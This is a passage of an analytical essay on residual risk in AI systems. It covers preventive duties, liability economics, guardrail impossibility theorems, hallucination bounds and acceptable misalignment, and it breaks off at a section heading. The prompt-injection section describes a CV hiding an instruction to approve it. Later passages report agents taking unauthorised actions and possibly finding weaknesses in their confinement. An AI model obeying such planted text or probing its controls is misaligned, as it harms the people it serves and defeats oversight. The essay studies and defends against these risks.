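# Residual risk in AI systems: preventive duties, standards and the line of acceptable risk

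## What residual risk is and why it leads to preventive duties

Residual risk is the risk that remains once every chosen safety measure is in place. The term comes from product safety, and lawmakers now also use it for artificial intelligence. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, allows companies to sell systems for certain sensitive uses ("high-risk" systems) only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act therefore allows for some remaining risk and addresses it with *preventive duties*, also called *ex ante* duties, which apply before anyone suffers harm and which a company can breach without hurting anybody. A speed limit works the same way, since a driver who exceeds it on an empty road still breaks the law. Under liability law, by contrast, a court orders whoever caused an injury to pay for it afterwards.

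### Terms and an example

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm. *Harm* is injury or loss, which under the AI Act includes damage to a person's health and interference with their fundamental rights. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard written to support the Act, uses the same two components. A *risk control* is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm.

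In a hypothetical emergency department, an AI system sorts 100,000 patients a year by urgency. Each patient visits once, and 5,000 of them are urgent cases. The AI wrongly sends some urgent patients to the back of the queue, and 5% of those patients die because a doctor doesn't see them in time. The hospital can add a check by a nurse or have staff sort patients without the AI.

| Who sorts the patients | Urgent cases missed | Avoidable deaths a year |
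|---|---|---|
| Staff without AI | 6% (300) | 15 |
| AI alone | 4% (200) | 10 |
| AI with a nurse's check | 2% (100) | 5 |

The hazard here is the AI's tendency to rank an urgent patient as a minor case, and the nurse's check is the risk control. The check makes a miss less likely but no less severe. With the AI alone, an urgent patient runs a 1 in 500 risk of an avoidable death. The check reduces this to 1 in 1,000, which is the residual risk. The five deaths that result in an average year are the *residual harm*. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this harm from residual risk, which is the potential for harm that remains after the risk is treated and exists before anything has gone wrong. The paper also cites guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that residual risk falls on users and affected communities as well as on the organisation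 that deploys the system. In this example, it falls on the patients, although the hospital chooses the controls.

A missed emergency is only one of several hazards. The system may also rank a sprained ankle as urgent and take a bed from someone who needs it, or it may fail on a busy night. Each hazard leaves some risk even after its own controls are in place. The *overall residual risk* is the risk that remains from all the system's hazards taken together. It must be evaluated separately because several risks that look small individually may add up to a risk nobody would have agreed to. Article 9(5) of the AI Act covers both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk, and CEN-CENELEC's draft has a separate step for each.

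An estimate of residual risk covers, at best, the hazards that someone has identified, so it leaves out *unknown risk*. The 4% in the table would come from testing, and tests contain only the cases that someone thought to include. If the AI also misses an uncommon form of stroke that no test patient had, that danger remains after the nurse's check just as the measured one does, but nobody has estimated it or judged it acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish uncertainties, which designers can study with evidence, from unknowns, for which they have no evidence. Robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, their main subject, have a great many unknowns.

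The term "residual risk" should also not cover risk that someone knowingly left untreated. If the hospital knows that the nurse's check halves the misses and drops it to save money, ten patients die instead of five. A known and available measure would have prevented five of those deaths. All ten could loosely be called residual, since they remain after the measures the hospital chose, but that label would hide the decision to drop the check. Van Lier and colleagues make the general point that a failure does not become acceptable because failures of some kind are inevitable.

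### The five premises

The argument that leads from residual risk to preventive duties, and from there to permission to use a system, has five premises:

1. Some risk remains whatever anyone does.
2. The use is still worth having.
3. Compensation after harm is not enough, so duties must apply beforehand.
4. Technical standards can spell out what those duties demand.
5. Whoever meets the standards has brought the risk to an acceptable level.

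Applied to the emergency department, the argument is roughly as follows. No way of sorting patients catches every urgent case. Five deaths are better than the fifteen that occur without the AI, so the hospital should have the system. The families' right to sue will not protect patients well enough, so the company that supplies the AI must assess and control its risks before selling it. A standard sets out how to do this, and a company that has followed it may sell the system. Any of these steps could be wrong even if the others are right. For instance, CEN-CENELEC's draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable level, which already weakens the last step somewhat.

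The third premise makes the duties preventive. Without it, a legislature could accept that risk remains and that the technology is worth having, but leave everything else to the courts.

### Why the threat of paying may not be enough

A company that expects to pay for deaths has a reason to prevent them. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, therefore class tort liability (the law of compensation for wrongful injury) as both preventive and responsive. They also hold that prevention is worth more where harm is irreversible, or so fast that any remedy would come too late. That is right, but it does not by itself favour regulation over liability, because the threat of damages would prevent irreversible deaths too if it worked perfectly. The third premise therefore needs some reason to think that it does not.

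Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account of when to regulate a risk in advance rather than rely on liability for the harm. His paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in 1984) compared the two systems on four points: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation.

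A companion paper turns part of this into a formula. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers a party that spends an amount *x* on care. Spending more lowers *p(x)*, the probability of an accident that would cause harm *h*. Society does best when the party minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A party that faces only the threat of liability minimises a different sum:

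*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the probability that the victim sues and *y* is the value of the party's assets. The party will take the care that would be right for a harm of *q · min(h, y)*, which is less than the true harm *h* whenever some victims do not sue or its assets would not cover the harm.

Some invented prices show how much this can matter. Let the nurse's check cost €40 a patient, or €4 million a year, and let a court award €2 million for each avoidable death. The check prevents five deaths, which is €10 million of harm, so it is well worth the money. Now suppose that only one bereaved family in five sues and wins. The check then saves the hospital €2 million in damages and still costs it €4 million, and a hospital that looked only at its accounts would drop it. (Real hospitals have other reasons to keep patients alive. The model leaves them out.)

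The strongest argument against relying on liability for AI seems to be that victims may not sue. Shavell gave two reasons why they may not. The harm may be hard to trace to its source, or it may be spread thinly over many people. The first reason applies in the emergency department, where some of the patients whom the AI misses would have died however quickly a doctor reached them. Suppose there are two such deaths for each avoidable one, and nobody can tell from the records which are which. The chance that the miss caused any given death is then one in three. Courts have traditionally awarded damages only where the defendant more probably than not caused the loss, so every family would lose, and the hospital would pay nothing even for the deaths it caused. Courts have sometimes awarded damages in proportion to the probability of causation instead, which would fix this particular problem.

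Victims face other obstacles before they reach the question of cause. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes lasting gaps in access to evidence that put people who sue over AI at a disadvantage. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that people use AI legal advice because they cannot afford a lawyer, but would need a lawyer to sue over its mistakes. Curl and Rozenshtein add the second of Shavell's cases, in which each member of a group loses too little to justify a lawsuit, though the group's total losses are large. They also note that developers pay for prevention first and usually pass the cost on to customers, whereas under liability the victim bears the loss until a slow and uncertain process ends.

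The worry about ability to pay is the *judgment-proof* injurer, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) defines as one without the assets to compensate its victims fully. Larger firms can be judgment-proof too, because what matters is the size of the possible harm relative to the firm's assets. Software makes this ratio worse because one fault repeats wherever the product runs. A start-up with €50 million in assets whose faulty update could do €500 million of damage across many hospitals can lose at most €50 million, so it has reason to take only as much care as a €50 million harm would justify. Many suppliers also limit their liability by contract. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* reports strong empirical evidence that firms behave this way, though it comes from studies of environmental liability rather than AI. Large hospitals and established manufacturers can pay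 for ordinary accidents without risking insolvency.

Differences in knowledge, however, favour liability over regulation. Firms generally know more about their own products than officials do, and Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects the gap to be wide in complex technical fields, where regulators find it hard not to defer to the companies they oversee. In Shavell's model, a regulator who cannot see each party's circumstances can do no better than set one standard of care for all, based on the average risk. A village clinic would then take more care than it should and a trauma centre too little, whereas under liability each would adjust its care to its own patients.

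The advantage has limits. Shavell extended the model to a case in which the regulator knows something about the danger that the parties do not. If the parties underestimate the risk, they take even less care than the weak threat of a lawsuit would otherwise lead them to take. This could easily happen with AI, because a single hospital might put three odd deaths down to chance, while an authority that received reports from a hundred hospitals would see a pattern.

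Administrative cost is the least clear of the four. Liability costs money only when someone has been harmed, while preventive duties cost money for every product, including those that would never have injured anyone. That favours liability where accidents are rare, but each case is expensive. According to Ball, by most estimates about half of the money awarded in US tort litigation reaches the victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. An administrative fund such as the US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program delivers an estimated 85%.

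### The case for relying on liability

Gabriel Weil, a US law professor, draws the opposite conclusion from much the same economics in *The case for AI liability* (2025). Experts disagree profoundly about how dangerous AI is, and he argues that without some agreement on the size of the risk, a legislature writing rules in advance is likely to make them far too loose or far too strict. Liability doesn't require that agreement, because what a company pays depends on the injuries that actually occur.

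Weil's other main argument is that a firm has little reason to do more once it has complied with a regulation. If the law requires a nurse's check, the hospital will provide one, but a supplier that had to pay for each of the five remaining deaths would keep looking for ways to reduce that number. Weil thinks that only *strict liability*, under which the injurer pays however careful it was, creates this pressure. He considers negligence law too narrow. When a driver in a heavy SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip justified taking so dangerous a vehicle. He expects courts to treat AI developers the same way and check only for well-established safety practices.

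Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also has an answer to the judgment-proof problem. He would add compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for near misses, so that a developer pays for the catastrophe it risked while it still has the means. In his example, an AI deceives people into joining a drug trial and injures 100 of them, at $100,000 each. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that chance is $2 billion, and each victim would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages.

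The scheme would be hard for courts to apply. Weil acknowledges that US doctrine reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, that judges distrust awards many times larger than the loss, and that somebody would have to estimate the 0.2%. He replies, fairly, that a regulator has to make the same estimate earlier and with less information. The method also fails if no near miss comes before the catastrophe, and it cannot cover harms for which no court could assess compensation, such as election interference. In a post for the research institute LawAI, he grants that liability does little about the undersupply of safety research, whose benefits go to everyone. He still maintains his main claim. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's notice of a talk that February, describes liability as "the central pillar of AI governance".

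Others who value tort law would give it a smaller role. Ball thinks it is reasonably well suited to the everyday harms that people and businesses will cause with AI, because judges can adapt the law as those harms appear, but poorly suited to policing developers for what their customers do. More liability may not lead to more safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other firms, which build products on it. Making the supplier liable directly raises spending on safety, but indirectly lowers it by cutting the profits that fund it. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the costs, and the supplier may in any case pass the cost of liability on through higher access fees. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* warns instead of excessive caution where a technology's risks are very uncertain.

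Weil's insurance requirement is fully a preventive duty, even though his scheme centres on liability. A developer that cannot buy a policy, or show enough capital to cover itself, may not deploy, so a company could breach the requirement without harming anyone. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid". Insurance has to be compulsory because a firm that could never pay a large judgment has no reason to insure against one. Weil and the drafters of the AI Act disagree about whether the law should demand only proof of funds or also prescribe how companies manage risk.

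Shavell recommended using both regulation and liability. In his model, the regulator sets a minimum standard, and parties that pose more than a low risk take more care than it requires because they may have to pay for the harm they cause. The regulator can therefore set the standard lower than it would without liability, and how much lower depends on how well liability works. If every victim sued and every injurer could pay, it would be best to have no regulatory standard. If suits are unlikely enough, or injurers' assets small enough, liability adds nothing and reducing risk depends entirely on the standard.

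The third premise is therefore a matter of degree, and how far it holds varies from one harm to the next, even within a single hospital. If an AI-controlled pump visibly gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose, the cause is clear and the defendant is solvent, so the case for detailed preventive duties is fairly weak. The case is strong for the patient who waited too long in the queue, because the family may never learn that the AI made a mistake. Compensation still has a role in both cases, because no one can write a rule in advance for the stroke that nobody thought to test.

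## Whether AI risk can be eliminated

The argument for preventive duties starts from the premise that some risk remains whatever anyone does. Saying that a risk "cannot be eliminated" may mean three things. Eliminating it may be *impossible in principle*, because a proof rules it out under stated assumptions. Better engineering then helps only if it makes one of those assumptions false. It may be *impossible with present methods*, though somebody may later find a way. Or it may be *possible but impractical*, because people know how to do it but won't accept the expense, delay or lost usefulness. For example, a hospital could eliminate deaths from mistakes in ordering its queue by having a doctor free for every arriving patient, but no hospital employs that many doctors.

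Most claims about AI are of the last two kinds. There are some proofs of impossibility, but they show that certain goals cannot all be met together, and people can usually give up one of them.

### Trading one error for another

The AI in the emergency department gives each patient a score for urgency, and the hospital chooses the score above which a patient goes to the front of the queue. With 5,000 urgent and 95,000 minor cases a year, the choice might look like this (the figures are invented):

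| Cut-off | Urgent cases missed | Minor cases sent to the front |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8% (400) | 2% (1,900) |
| Middle | 4% (200) | 10% (9,500) |
| Lenient | 1% (50) | 40% (38,000) |
| None: everyone goes to the front | 0% (0) | 100% (95,000) |

The middle row is the system from the earlier example, used without a nurse's check. The bottom row eliminates missed cases by putting everyone at the front of the queue, so urgent patients no longer get priority. Even the lenient cut-off would put 42,950 people at the front, 88% of them minor cases, and the urgent patients would have to wait among them. The hospital could eliminate missed cases tomorrow, but it rejects that option because it would delay urgent patients too much.

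The two errors trade off because the scores of urgent and minor cases overlap. A heart attack and a pulled muscle can produce the same complaint, pulse and blood pressure in two people of the same age. Any rule that uses only those records must treat both patients alike, so it must be wrong about one of them. With those records alone, the error is unavoidable even in principle, but a blood test adds information and can lower both error rates at once. In practice, the hospital is therefore limited by cost and present methods, and it must also run a great many test cases before it can know that a low error rate is real.

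A stricter kind of conflict appears when the hospital compares groups of patients. Suppose half the patients are over 60, and 8% of them are urgent cases, against 2% of the younger half. At the middle cut-off, the AI misses 4% of urgent cases and sends 10% of minor cases to the front in both groups, which looks fair. Among the older patients, it sends 3,840 urgent cases and 4,600 minor ones to the front, so 45% of its alarms are right. Among the younger patients, the figures are 960 and 4,900, so only 16% are right. Nurses who notice this may stop taking alarms about younger patients seriously.

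The hospital could apply the strict cut-off to younger patients only. The AI would send forward 920 urgent and 980 minor cases from that group, and 48% of the alarms would be correct, close to the figure for older patients. But it would miss 8% of the young urgent cases instead of 4%, which means 40 more missed patients and two more deaths a year.

No cleverer choice of cut-offs gets around this. For any group, let *p* be the share of urgent cases (the *base rate*), *v* the share of alarms that are right, *m* the share of urgent cases missed and *f* the share of minor cases that set off an alarm. Simple counting gives

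*f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)*

If two groups have different base rates, a system that raises any false alarms cannot, even in principle, have the same *v*, *m* and *f* for both. The hospital can still equalise the measures it considers most important, but it cannot decide which those are by arithmetic alone. A more accurate system would also leave fewer errors to distribute between the groups.

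### What a filter can and cannot guarantee

Companies that offer language models usually place a filter, or *guardrail*, between the model and the user. It is meant to stop forbidden outputs and let everything else through. Here too, these goals may conflict. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, proved when a filter can achieve both without mistakes.

They treat a *policy* as a set of forbidden texts. A policy is *decidable* if there is an algorithm that takes any text, always finishes, and correctly answers whether the text is in the set. Their theorem covers a model that can produce any finite text, given a suitable prompt and suitable random choices. For such a model, a perfect filter, which stops all the forbidden outputs and lets all the permitted ones through, exists for every decidable policy and for no other. The proof is short:

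1. If the policy is decidable, the filter can run the deciding algorithm on each output and block whatever the algorithm identifies as forbidden.
2. For the other direction, suppose that somebody owns a perfect filter and wants to know whether a certain text is forbidden.
3. The owner runs the model on one combination of prompt and random choices after another until it produces that text. The search must end, because the model can produce any text.
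4. The owner gives the filter the text and the prompt that led to it. A perfect filter makes no mistakes about texts that the model produces, so it blocks this one only if the policy forbids it.
5. Steps 3 and 4 work for every text and always finish, so together they are an algorithm that decides the policy. If no such algorithm exists, neither does the perfect filter.

For an undecidable policy, the filter must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only a finite number, someone could add a list of corrections and have a perfect filter, which is impossible for an undecidable policy.

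Whether this matters depends on which policies are undecidable. A ban on listed phrases is decidable because a program can search for them, but a ban on harmful programs is undecidable. For example, a model might write scripts for the hospital's computers under a policy that forbids any script that would delete patient records. For any calculation, there is a script that carries it out and then deletes the records. That script does harm only if the calculation finishes. A filter that judged all such scripts correctly could therefore tell whether any calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Amer and colleagues show that two other policies are undecidable. One forbids every false statement of arithmetic and no true one, and the other forbids every message that would lead a perfectly obedient reader to do harm. They add that people are not perfectly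 obedient, so the second result is not a theorem about persuasion.

The result is less damaging to real filters than it may sound. It gives no lower bound on the average error rate, because the infinitely many mistakes may all concern texts that hardly ever occur. For any given pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks less than one permitted output in a million, although no single method can construct it in every case. The theorem also does not apply as it stands to real models, because they stop at some maximum length. Their possible outputs are therefore finite in number, and a filter could in principle check each one against a complete list of forbidden outputs. The theorem does rule out a general method for constructing perfect filters, which is weaker than showing that any particular filter must fail.

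A filter's low average error rate offers little protection against attackers, who look for the rare text that gets through. Amer and colleagues give a simple formula for the expected loss. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs at least €1 million, the expected loss is at least €100 per use, however well the filter performs with everyone else.

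Exact enforcement is also possible for actions. A monitor that watches a script run can stop it as it issues a command to delete patient records, even though no filter can determine from the text of every script whether it will do so. The monitor blocks every such deletion and nothing else. Someone must specify the harmful actions in advance, and the monitor must observe every action and be able to stop it. This method doesn't work where the harm lies in the content of a text. Writing a file is an ordinary action, and a monitor that has to determine whether the file contains dangerous instructions has the same limitation as a filter.

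The theorem shows that no filter can, even in principle, block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted. A filter that blocks everything would eliminate forbidden outputs, but it would sacrifice too many permitted ones. This could reduce safety, since an over-strict filter could withhold a warning or a remedy that someone needed, as Amer and colleagues point out. They recommend that a rule about the meaning or effect of outputs set a tolerated error rate, for a described pattern of use and a described attacker, rather than an absolute ban.

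### Must language models state falsehoods?

Language models sometimes make plausible but false statements, called *hallucinations*. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that part of the cause is statistical and would remain even if the training text contained no errors. Their argument is about *arbitrary facts*, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a rule.

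During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. A good predictor is *calibrated*, like a weather forecaster whose 30% chances of rain are followed by rain 30% of the time. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear there exactly once. By a statistical rule that goes back to Turing, the share of things seen once so far is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. So about 20% of the birthday statements in any further text would be new to the model, and about 20% of those a calibrated model produces will be absent from its training text. The model has no basis for choosing the right date in these cases, and only one of 365 dates is right for each person, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

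Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". For a *base model*, which has had only pretraining, they proved that with 99% probability

*error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With *s* at 20%, 364 possible wrong dates, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 90%, and the formula gives no useful bound. Even when the bound is useful, it gives only a minimum error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*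 (2025) tested the earlier version of the bound and found that the weights needed to turn it into an exact prediction varied a good deal between models and data sets.

Many facts are outside the argument's scope. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, because arithmetic follows rules. They also see none for it to invent the titles of books and articles, because most real titles appear many times in the training text. Models have made both kinds of mistake, but for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

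A model can decline to answer even questions about birthdays. Kalai and Vempala warn, despite their title, against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues say that it is inevitable only for base models. They give a trivial counterexample, a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated, so the proof does not apply to it. Training a model further after pretraining likewise tends to reduce both hallucination and calibration.

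According to Kalai and colleagues, models still guess largely because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even an answer with a small chance of being right scored better on average. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 75% confident, and deducting three points for a wrong answer. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. One with a 70% chance loses 0.2 points on average, so "I don't know", which scores zero, is the better reply. In general, a confidence threshold of *t* needs a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*).

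Giving up calibration is not enough to stop a model from producing false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, any model that produces statements from outside its training text will, with high probability, produce some false ones, and that more training text alone does not prevent this. They assume that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that nothing in the training text helps to tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but not for a sum the model can calculate or a date it can look up.

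So hallucination is unavoidable in principle only for models that make unsupported statements about arbitrary facts. Eliminating it from a finished product would require a model so cautious that it withheld too many useful answers. When a model abstains, someone else also has to make the decision and may get it wrong. Suppose the triage AI abstains on its hardest patients, including 1,000 urgent cases, and misses 1% of the other 4,000 urgent cases. If staff miss 10% of the hard urgent cases, the hospital misses 140 in total instead of 200, and seven patients die instead of ten.

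### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which a language model treats text as an instruction when it should only read it. On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. In one example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

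Programmers have dealt with a similar attack on databases, called SQL injection, for nearly thirty years, and they know how to prevent it completely. They separate the command from the data in each query, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stretch of text and predicts what should come next. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the data as data or by training the model to give priority to instructions. Blocking known attack phrases achieves little, since attackers can reword them endlessly. David C concludes that prompt injection will remain a residual risk, that buyers should be wary of any product claiming to stop it, and that a language model may not be suitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

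This is mostly a claim about present methods, since the post refers to "current" models and to attacks that "may never" be fully preventable. But it also calls language models inherently confusable, and the news site CyberScoop reported the agency as saying that the problem was impossible to eliminate entirely. No proof supports that stronger claim. Amer and colleagues, who discuss the post, note that an AI which reads documents is not the perfectly obedient reader in their theorem, so the theorem does not prove it either. A future kind of model that kept instructions and data separate would not have this weakness. A hospital that buys a system today will still face the risk for the life of the product.

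The hospital can reduce the severity of an attack more than its probability. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain control of any tool the model can use, and to limit those tools with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. A simple rule is that a model reading text from an outsider should have no more access than the outsider. A sentence hidden in a referral letter might move one patient ahead of others if the triage AI can only suggest a place in the queue, but it could kill someone if the AI can also change prescriptions. Software can enforce such limits exactly because they apply to actions it can observe and stop.

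The NCSC still held this view in May 2026, when it joined agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand in publishing the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The guidance covers *agents*, AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks on their own. The agencies say that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them, including prompt injection, and that organisations should use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so many organisations are evidently not following that advice.

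On 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC issued interim advice on agents, with formal guidance to follow. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the agency told organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into a model, to confine higher-risk agents to isolated environments, and to be able to halt them immediately. It also warned that an agent may discover weaknesses in the controls that confine it. Such weaknesses are a problem for exact enforcement too, because a monitor cannot guarantee anything about actions it does not observe.

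### The argument for accepting some misalignment

A system is *misaligned* when its behaviour departs from human values. Van Lier and colleagues argue that robots which go on learning after they leave the factory will always be somewhat misaligned, and that designers should plan for this. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Such robots will meet situations and learn behaviour that their designers could not foresee, so the designers cannot check everything in advance.
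2. Making the robot a moral agent in its own right is not a realistic solution. It might require something like consciousness, and a robot that chose its own values might not choose ours.
3. Giving the robot a set of human values will not fully work either. Somebody has to choose the values without consulting everyone. A short list leaves much open to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. Values change, and engineers may be unable to encode them with all their exceptions.
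4. Full alignment is therefore impossible, and incidents will keep happening.
5. Bringing a robot closer to full alignment does not make it acceptable, because a closely aligned robot can still learn something intolerable.
6. Designers should therefore ask under what conditions the remaining misalignment is acceptable, instead of only trying to reduce it.

The fourth step is too strong. The paper calls full alignment impossible both in theory and in practice, but only one of the difficulties in the third step is an impossibility in principle. People hold conflicting values, and no robot can act on all of them at once, a problem much like the conflict between measures of fairness. Changing values, however, call for updates, and the difficulty of encoding values is a limit of present methods. The argument needs only the weaker claim, which is hard to dispute, that designers will not have achieved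 full alignment by the time people start using the robots.

The fifth step is more original. Suppose a care robot does what its owner would want in 9,999 situations out of 10,000, but in the remaining one it keeps the front door locked during a fire. Another robot puts the cups in the wrong cupboard every week. The first robot is better aligned if we only count mistakes, but most people would rather live with the second.

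Van Lier and colleagues set three conditions for accepting residual risk. The risk must be *limited*, with credible bounds on the harm the system can do. This depends on the probability and severity of the harm, the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, how long the effects last, whether they can be reversed, and whether small risks add up. So a frequent failure may be tolerable if it is easily repaired, but a possible catastrophe is not acceptable just because it is unlikely. The risk must also be *justified* to the public, which depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress. A technology may be widely accepted only because the people it endangers lack information or alternatives. Finally, the judgement must stay *modifiable* as conditions change. Their example is a playground that was safe when it was built but became dangerous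 when hotter summers made the equipment hot enough to burn children.

In the emergency department, the nurse's check helps limit the risk. The risk would still be hard to justify if most of the missed patients spoke little of the local language, and the hospital could not revise its judgement unless it recorded misses and could switch the system off. A low number of deaths is therefore not enough to meet the conditions.

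The paper proposes introducing robots in stages to keep the judgement open. Engineers first establish what a robot can and cannot do, and experts who know the setting then decide whether it belongs there. The robot next works under supervision in an organisation such as a hospital or museum, and it may enter private homes only after that. The people in charge can stop at each stage. The paper develops this scheme for robots and leaves systems based on language models to future work. A chatbot that a company releases to the whole public at once goes through no such stages unless the company creates them.

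### Avoiding the risk by not using the system

Not using an AI system eliminates its risk. The premise that some risk remains whatever anyone does is therefore false if taken literally, and its defenders should say that some risk remains if anyone uses the system. The correction matters because it shows that the remaining risk results from a choice to use the system.

The strength of the objection depends on what would happen without the AI. In the emergency department, refusing the system would remove the risk from AI but raise avoidable deaths from five a year to fifteen. Amer and colleagues want policymakers to count the harms of not using a technology as well as those of using it. But if staff alone missed only 2% of urgent cases, five patients would die each year with or without the AI, and the hospital would take on hazards that nobody has yet identified without saving any lives. The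 objection would then be decisive, unless the AI had some other benefit, such as freeing nurses for other work. The objection is also strong where an AI does something that nobody needed done.

Several sources treat non-use as an option. Van Lier and colleagues would keep a robot out of use if its makers cannot credibly limit the risk. They also advise against rearranging a workplace to suit a robot that does the job worse than people do. According to the NCSC's guidance on agents, quoted in Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, an agent is not ready for deployment if an organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright.

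Organisations rarely have to choose between deploying a whole system and deploying none of it. The NCSC's August advice starts with the question of how much autonomy a system really needs, and the five countries' agencies suggest that, before handing a low-value process to an agent, organisations consider dropping it altogether. A hospital can avoid part of the risk by letting the AI suggest a queue position but not change a prescription.

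### "Unavoidable" as an excuse

Calling a risk unavoidable can make it seem that nobody is to blame for the harm. Amer and colleagues anticipated that people might use their theorem this way, and they call it a moral failure to cite the impossibility of perfect filters to avoid responsibility. They are equally critical of companies that promise perfection. They also think a human overseer is not enough if that person lacks the information, time or authority to refuse what the system proposes.

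The excuse usually rests on a mistake in reasoning, because a particular error may be avoidable even if some errors are inevitable. By the theorem, every filter for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes, but anyone who knows of a particular mistake can correct it by adding the misclassified text to a list. A company therefore cannot use the theorem to explain why it left a known fault in place.

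The statistical argument about falsehoods does not excuse preventable errors either. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 because their legal research contained court cases that a language model had made up. Real court decisions that lawyers cite tend to appear in many documents, so a calibrated model need not get them wrong. The lawyers could also have looked the cases up.

One safeguard against the excuse is to ask whether the speaker means that eliminating the risk is impossible in principle, impossible with present methods, or too expensive. Someone who says it is impossible in principle should be able to name the proof and show that its assumptions fit the system. A claim about present methods needs a date, and somebody has to check it again when methods improve. If the reason is cost, as when the hospital drops the nurse's check, the speaker should say how much eliminating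 the risk would cost and who decided against paying for it.

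## How to decide that a remaining risk is acceptable

Lawmakers and regulators use four general tests to decide whether a remaining risk is acceptable: a fixed numerical limit, cost-benefit analysis, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") and AFAP ("as far as possible"). The same risk can pass one test and fail another, so whether a hospital may lawfully decline to pay for a further reduction in risk can depend on which test it has to meet.

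To compare them, suppose that the emergency department is in Britain and already uses the AI with a nurse's check. Five of its 100,000 patients die avoidably each year, which is a residual risk of 1 in 20,000 per patient. A second check, by a doctor, would cost £100 a patient, or £10 million a year. It would halve the number of missed cases and so prevent 2.5 deaths a year, at £4 million each.

### Accepted, acceptable, tolerable and negligible risk

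An *accepted* risk is one that people live with, perhaps without knowing it. Patients who have never heard of the AI, for example, accept its risk only in the sense that they keep coming to the hospital. A risk is *acceptable* when a stated decision-maker, using a stated test, judges that it may remain. The fact that people live with a risk therefore does not show that it is acceptable.

Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people choose between options, each with its own risk, costs and benefits, rather than accepting a risk in isolation. A risk of 1 in 20,000 may therefore be acceptable if fifteen people a year would die without the AI, but unacceptable once another supplier offers a system that would reduce that to one.

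British safety regulators also speak of *tolerable* risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, explains how it makes decisions mainly in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). People tolerate a risk to secure a benefit, such as a job or an electricity supply. In return, they expect somebody to assess the risk properly, keep the residual risk as low as reasonably practicable, and review it as knowledge and technology change, and the risk is acceptable only while this work continues.

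A *negligible* risk is so small that people ignore it in daily life. HSE calls such risks "broadly acceptable" and does not usually ask for more precautions, although the law still requires employers to take any that are reasonably practicable.

### A fixed numerical limit

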